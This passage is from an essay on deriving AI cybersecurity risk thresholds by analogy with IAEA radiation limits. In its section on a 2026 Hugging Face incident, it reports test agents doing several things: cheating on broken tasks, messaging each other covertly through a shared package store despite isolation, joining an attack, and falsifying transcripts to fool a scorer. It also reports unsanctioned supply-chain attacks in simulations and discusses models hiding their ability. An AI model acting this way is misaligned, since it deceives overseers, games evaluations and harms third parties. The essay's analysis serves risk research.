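*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds much fuller versions of this calculation. It models nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success to get an expected annual loss.

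They followed the procedure in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which starts with scenarios, sets a baseline without AI, and then estimates how AI changes each factor. The order is similar to the IAEA's, but the result is an estimate of risk rather than a threshold. To get a threshold, a regulator would have to choose a tolerable loss and work backwards.

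Murray and colleagues used expert judgement to link test scores to harm. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals demand money to restore the victim's data or keep it private. They estimated how each factor would change if a model could complete increasingly difficult tasks from two public tests, then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts, and one human specialist reviewed its estimates.

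In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of October 2025 increased the expected loss. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages. These decreases may therefore reflect the estimation method more than the effect of AI.

Specialists differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than over probabilities of success, although probabilities have less room to vary because they cannot exceed 1. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The disagreement over quantities favours the conditional design,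 which does not need the number of attackers or attempts.

Working backwards from a limit on loss to a task would also be harder with the simulated experts. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks a model could complete, so a regulator could find the first task at which the estimated loss passed the limit. The simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell as tasks became harder, so one limit could correspond to several tasks.

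Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Publishing the numbers is still useful because it lets a critic dispute a specific factor in a specific scenario.

### An experiment with novices

Experiments could replace some of the experts' guesses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without language models. Independent judges assessed the results. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

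Language models had by then outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning. A threshold based on those scores could have implied a large uplift that the trial did not find. Written tests do not measure manual skill or whether a novice can get useful answers from a model and apply them.

The trial could have missed a real uplift. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly minus 9 to plus 6 percentage points. In the invented cyber example, a result like this would rule out an added probability of 0.10 but not 0.01. Researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%.

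The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are less capable than newer ones. A regulator wanting a current measure of uplift would have to keep repeating a slow trial, whereas AISI can rerun a cyber range in days. But AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy, so it has no comparable evidence for the novice scenario in cybersecurity.

### Whether ability can be measured like activity

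A regulator could set a separate test for each type of attack, just as the IAEA made a separate calculation for each scenario. Separate tests would address the objection that capability, unlike activity, is not a single quantity. A model may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at planning an attack, and the danger of a radionuclide also depends on the scenario, as cobalt-60 and americium-241 show.

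This approach accounts only for the scenarios on the list. Radiation has a limited number of routes into the body, but nobody can list every way an AI system might help an attacker. Murray and colleagues say their method cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack. If the regulator misses the most dangerous scenario, the lowest threshold it calculates will be too high.

A model's measured ability can also rise after the test, because users find better prompts, connect it to better tools or let it run for longer. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task to keep results comparable over time, and says this limit understates what they can do. On its cyber ranges, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

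An AI model can become more dangerous after release as the tools available to it improve. The IAEA allowed for a simpler version of this problem, since plutonium-241 becomes more dangerous as it decays. An AI tester could use the best available tools and a large budget, then add a safety margin. But the laws of decay determine how the mixture in a plutonium source changes, while any margin for future tools is a guess. AISI's mistaken prediction about Zero Energy suggests that even specialists can guess badly, so a regulator would need to retest models after release.

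### Moving targets and gradual losses

Companies strengthen their networks after attacks, whereas human bone marrow does not become more resistant to radiation after accidents with lost sources. The NCSC now urges organisations to deal with software vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. If they did, a model that could take over a typical network this year might fail next year. Attackers also change their methods, which can alter the loss per attack. Murray and colleagues cite a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. They leave improvements in defence out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

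A regulator could fix the target, just as the IAEA fixed its scenarios, and publish a new one each year. The threshold would then be clearly defined, for example as the ability to take over a standard company network of 2026. But developers would have to keep up with a rule that changed every year, whereas the D-values seem to have stayed the same for 20 years.

A harder objection is that financial losses have no equivalent of the threshold dose for radiation burns. Cyberattacks cause losses of every size, and no particular sum marks the start of severe harm. The tolerated loss T is therefore a political choice, and doubling it doubles the added probability permitted by the probability-weighted formula.

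The attacker's chance of success may still rise sharply at some point. In the ten-step example, doubling the tolerated loss raises the permitted reliability per step by only 7%. The results on Zero Energy are consistent with a sharp rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the Astra models always did. Three models are too few to show the shape of the curve, but if other ranges gave similar results, a regulator could put the threshold where success rises sharply. The regulator could then define a dangerous ability without deciding how large a loss is acceptable.

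### The Hugging Face incident

Most of these calculations treat a model as a single attacker, but a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how much the number of copies can matter. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that can use software tools) and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

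Errors in the test made some tasks impossible, and many of the agents working on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

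Regulators add the A/D ratios of radioactive sources only if the sources are close together ("collocated", in the NRC's term). OpenAI's agents ran in separate computing environments, so a rule like this would have counted each one separately. A rule for AI would have to depend on which copies can communicate, and OpenAI had believed that its agents could not communicate with each other.

Addition may also be the wrong operation. Two sources at the same distance deliver the sum of their doses. If n copies of a model attack independently and each has probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

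1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.01, the formula gives a 63% chance for 100 copies and 99.9% for 700. Extra copies help much less if every copy fails for the same reason. If the copies share what they learn, the chance may be higher than the formula gives.

METR found signs of such cooperation. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks to get information for the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. It cautions that the difficulty of these milestones is hard to judge, and that the agents did not find a general way to cheat the scorer during the period it studied. Testers could measure the effect of cooperation by running the same cyber range with one, ten and a hundred copies of an agent, with and without communication.

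The incident is also a useful check on a threshold based on single runs. OpenAI's test included GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, although the main model in the attack was unreleased. If Sol agents contributed to the breach, a threshold based on that range would have classed them as safe. The breach and the range are only loosely comparable, because Hugging Face's network was different and the agents had found working credentials on the internet. Such a case would resemble a severe injury from a source below its D-value, which would lead the IAEA to look for a scenario missing from its model.

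The probability-weighted design would also have missed the July attack, because a forecast of attacks by criminals would not have included one in which no criminal took part. The conditional design handles such cases better because it covers what could happen once control has failed, whatever the cause. AISI now studies these failures separately. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out attacks nobody had requested more often than two earlier models did, which bears on how often control might fail.

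The July incident is also relevant to the objection that models may behave differently when tested. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. The cases it found were small trials, but it could not rule out others. The agents were trying to convince an automated scorer that they had solved their tasks properly. This would make a model look more capable than it is, but a model that hides its ability is the greater danger for a threshold.

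Testers can guard against false successes by checking the target itself, which may be harder for an agent to falsify than its own transcript. They have no equally simple way to tell whether a model that failed was unable to do the task or didn't try. Successes are therefore much better evidence that a model is above a threshold than failures are that it is below one. The IAEA didn't have this problem, because a source's activity doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

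### The harms that fit the method best

The takeover of a specified type of computer network comes closest to meeting the IAEA's conditions. Testers can describe the scenario exactly, repeat it cheaply and measure success without guessing how many criminals there are. Real attacks also provide some evidence for checking the result. A conditional threshold for this event seems feasible now, provided that regulators update the target network and test agents in groups as well as individually. A threshold for the total cost of cybercrime is much further off, because it requires estimates of the number of attackers and the size of losses, which are the figures experts disagree about most.

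Biological weapons fit the first step better than cyberattacks do, because the harm is death or serious illness, as it was for the IAEA. But the link between a model's ability and that harm is much weaker. Researchers can measure whether novices complete harmless laboratory tasks, but they cannot safely test the remaining steps that lead to harm. There is also no record of AI-assisted biological attacks to check a threshold against. A regulator could derive a limit for one laboratory skill but would have to rely on expert judgement for the later steps.

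Harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice also covers, fits this approach worst. A system might slightly change the opinions of millions of people without seriously harming any of them. The total effect would depend mainly on how many people it reached, as with cancers from small doses of radiation. The D-value leaves out cancer, so an AI threshold derived the same way would leave out most manipulation.
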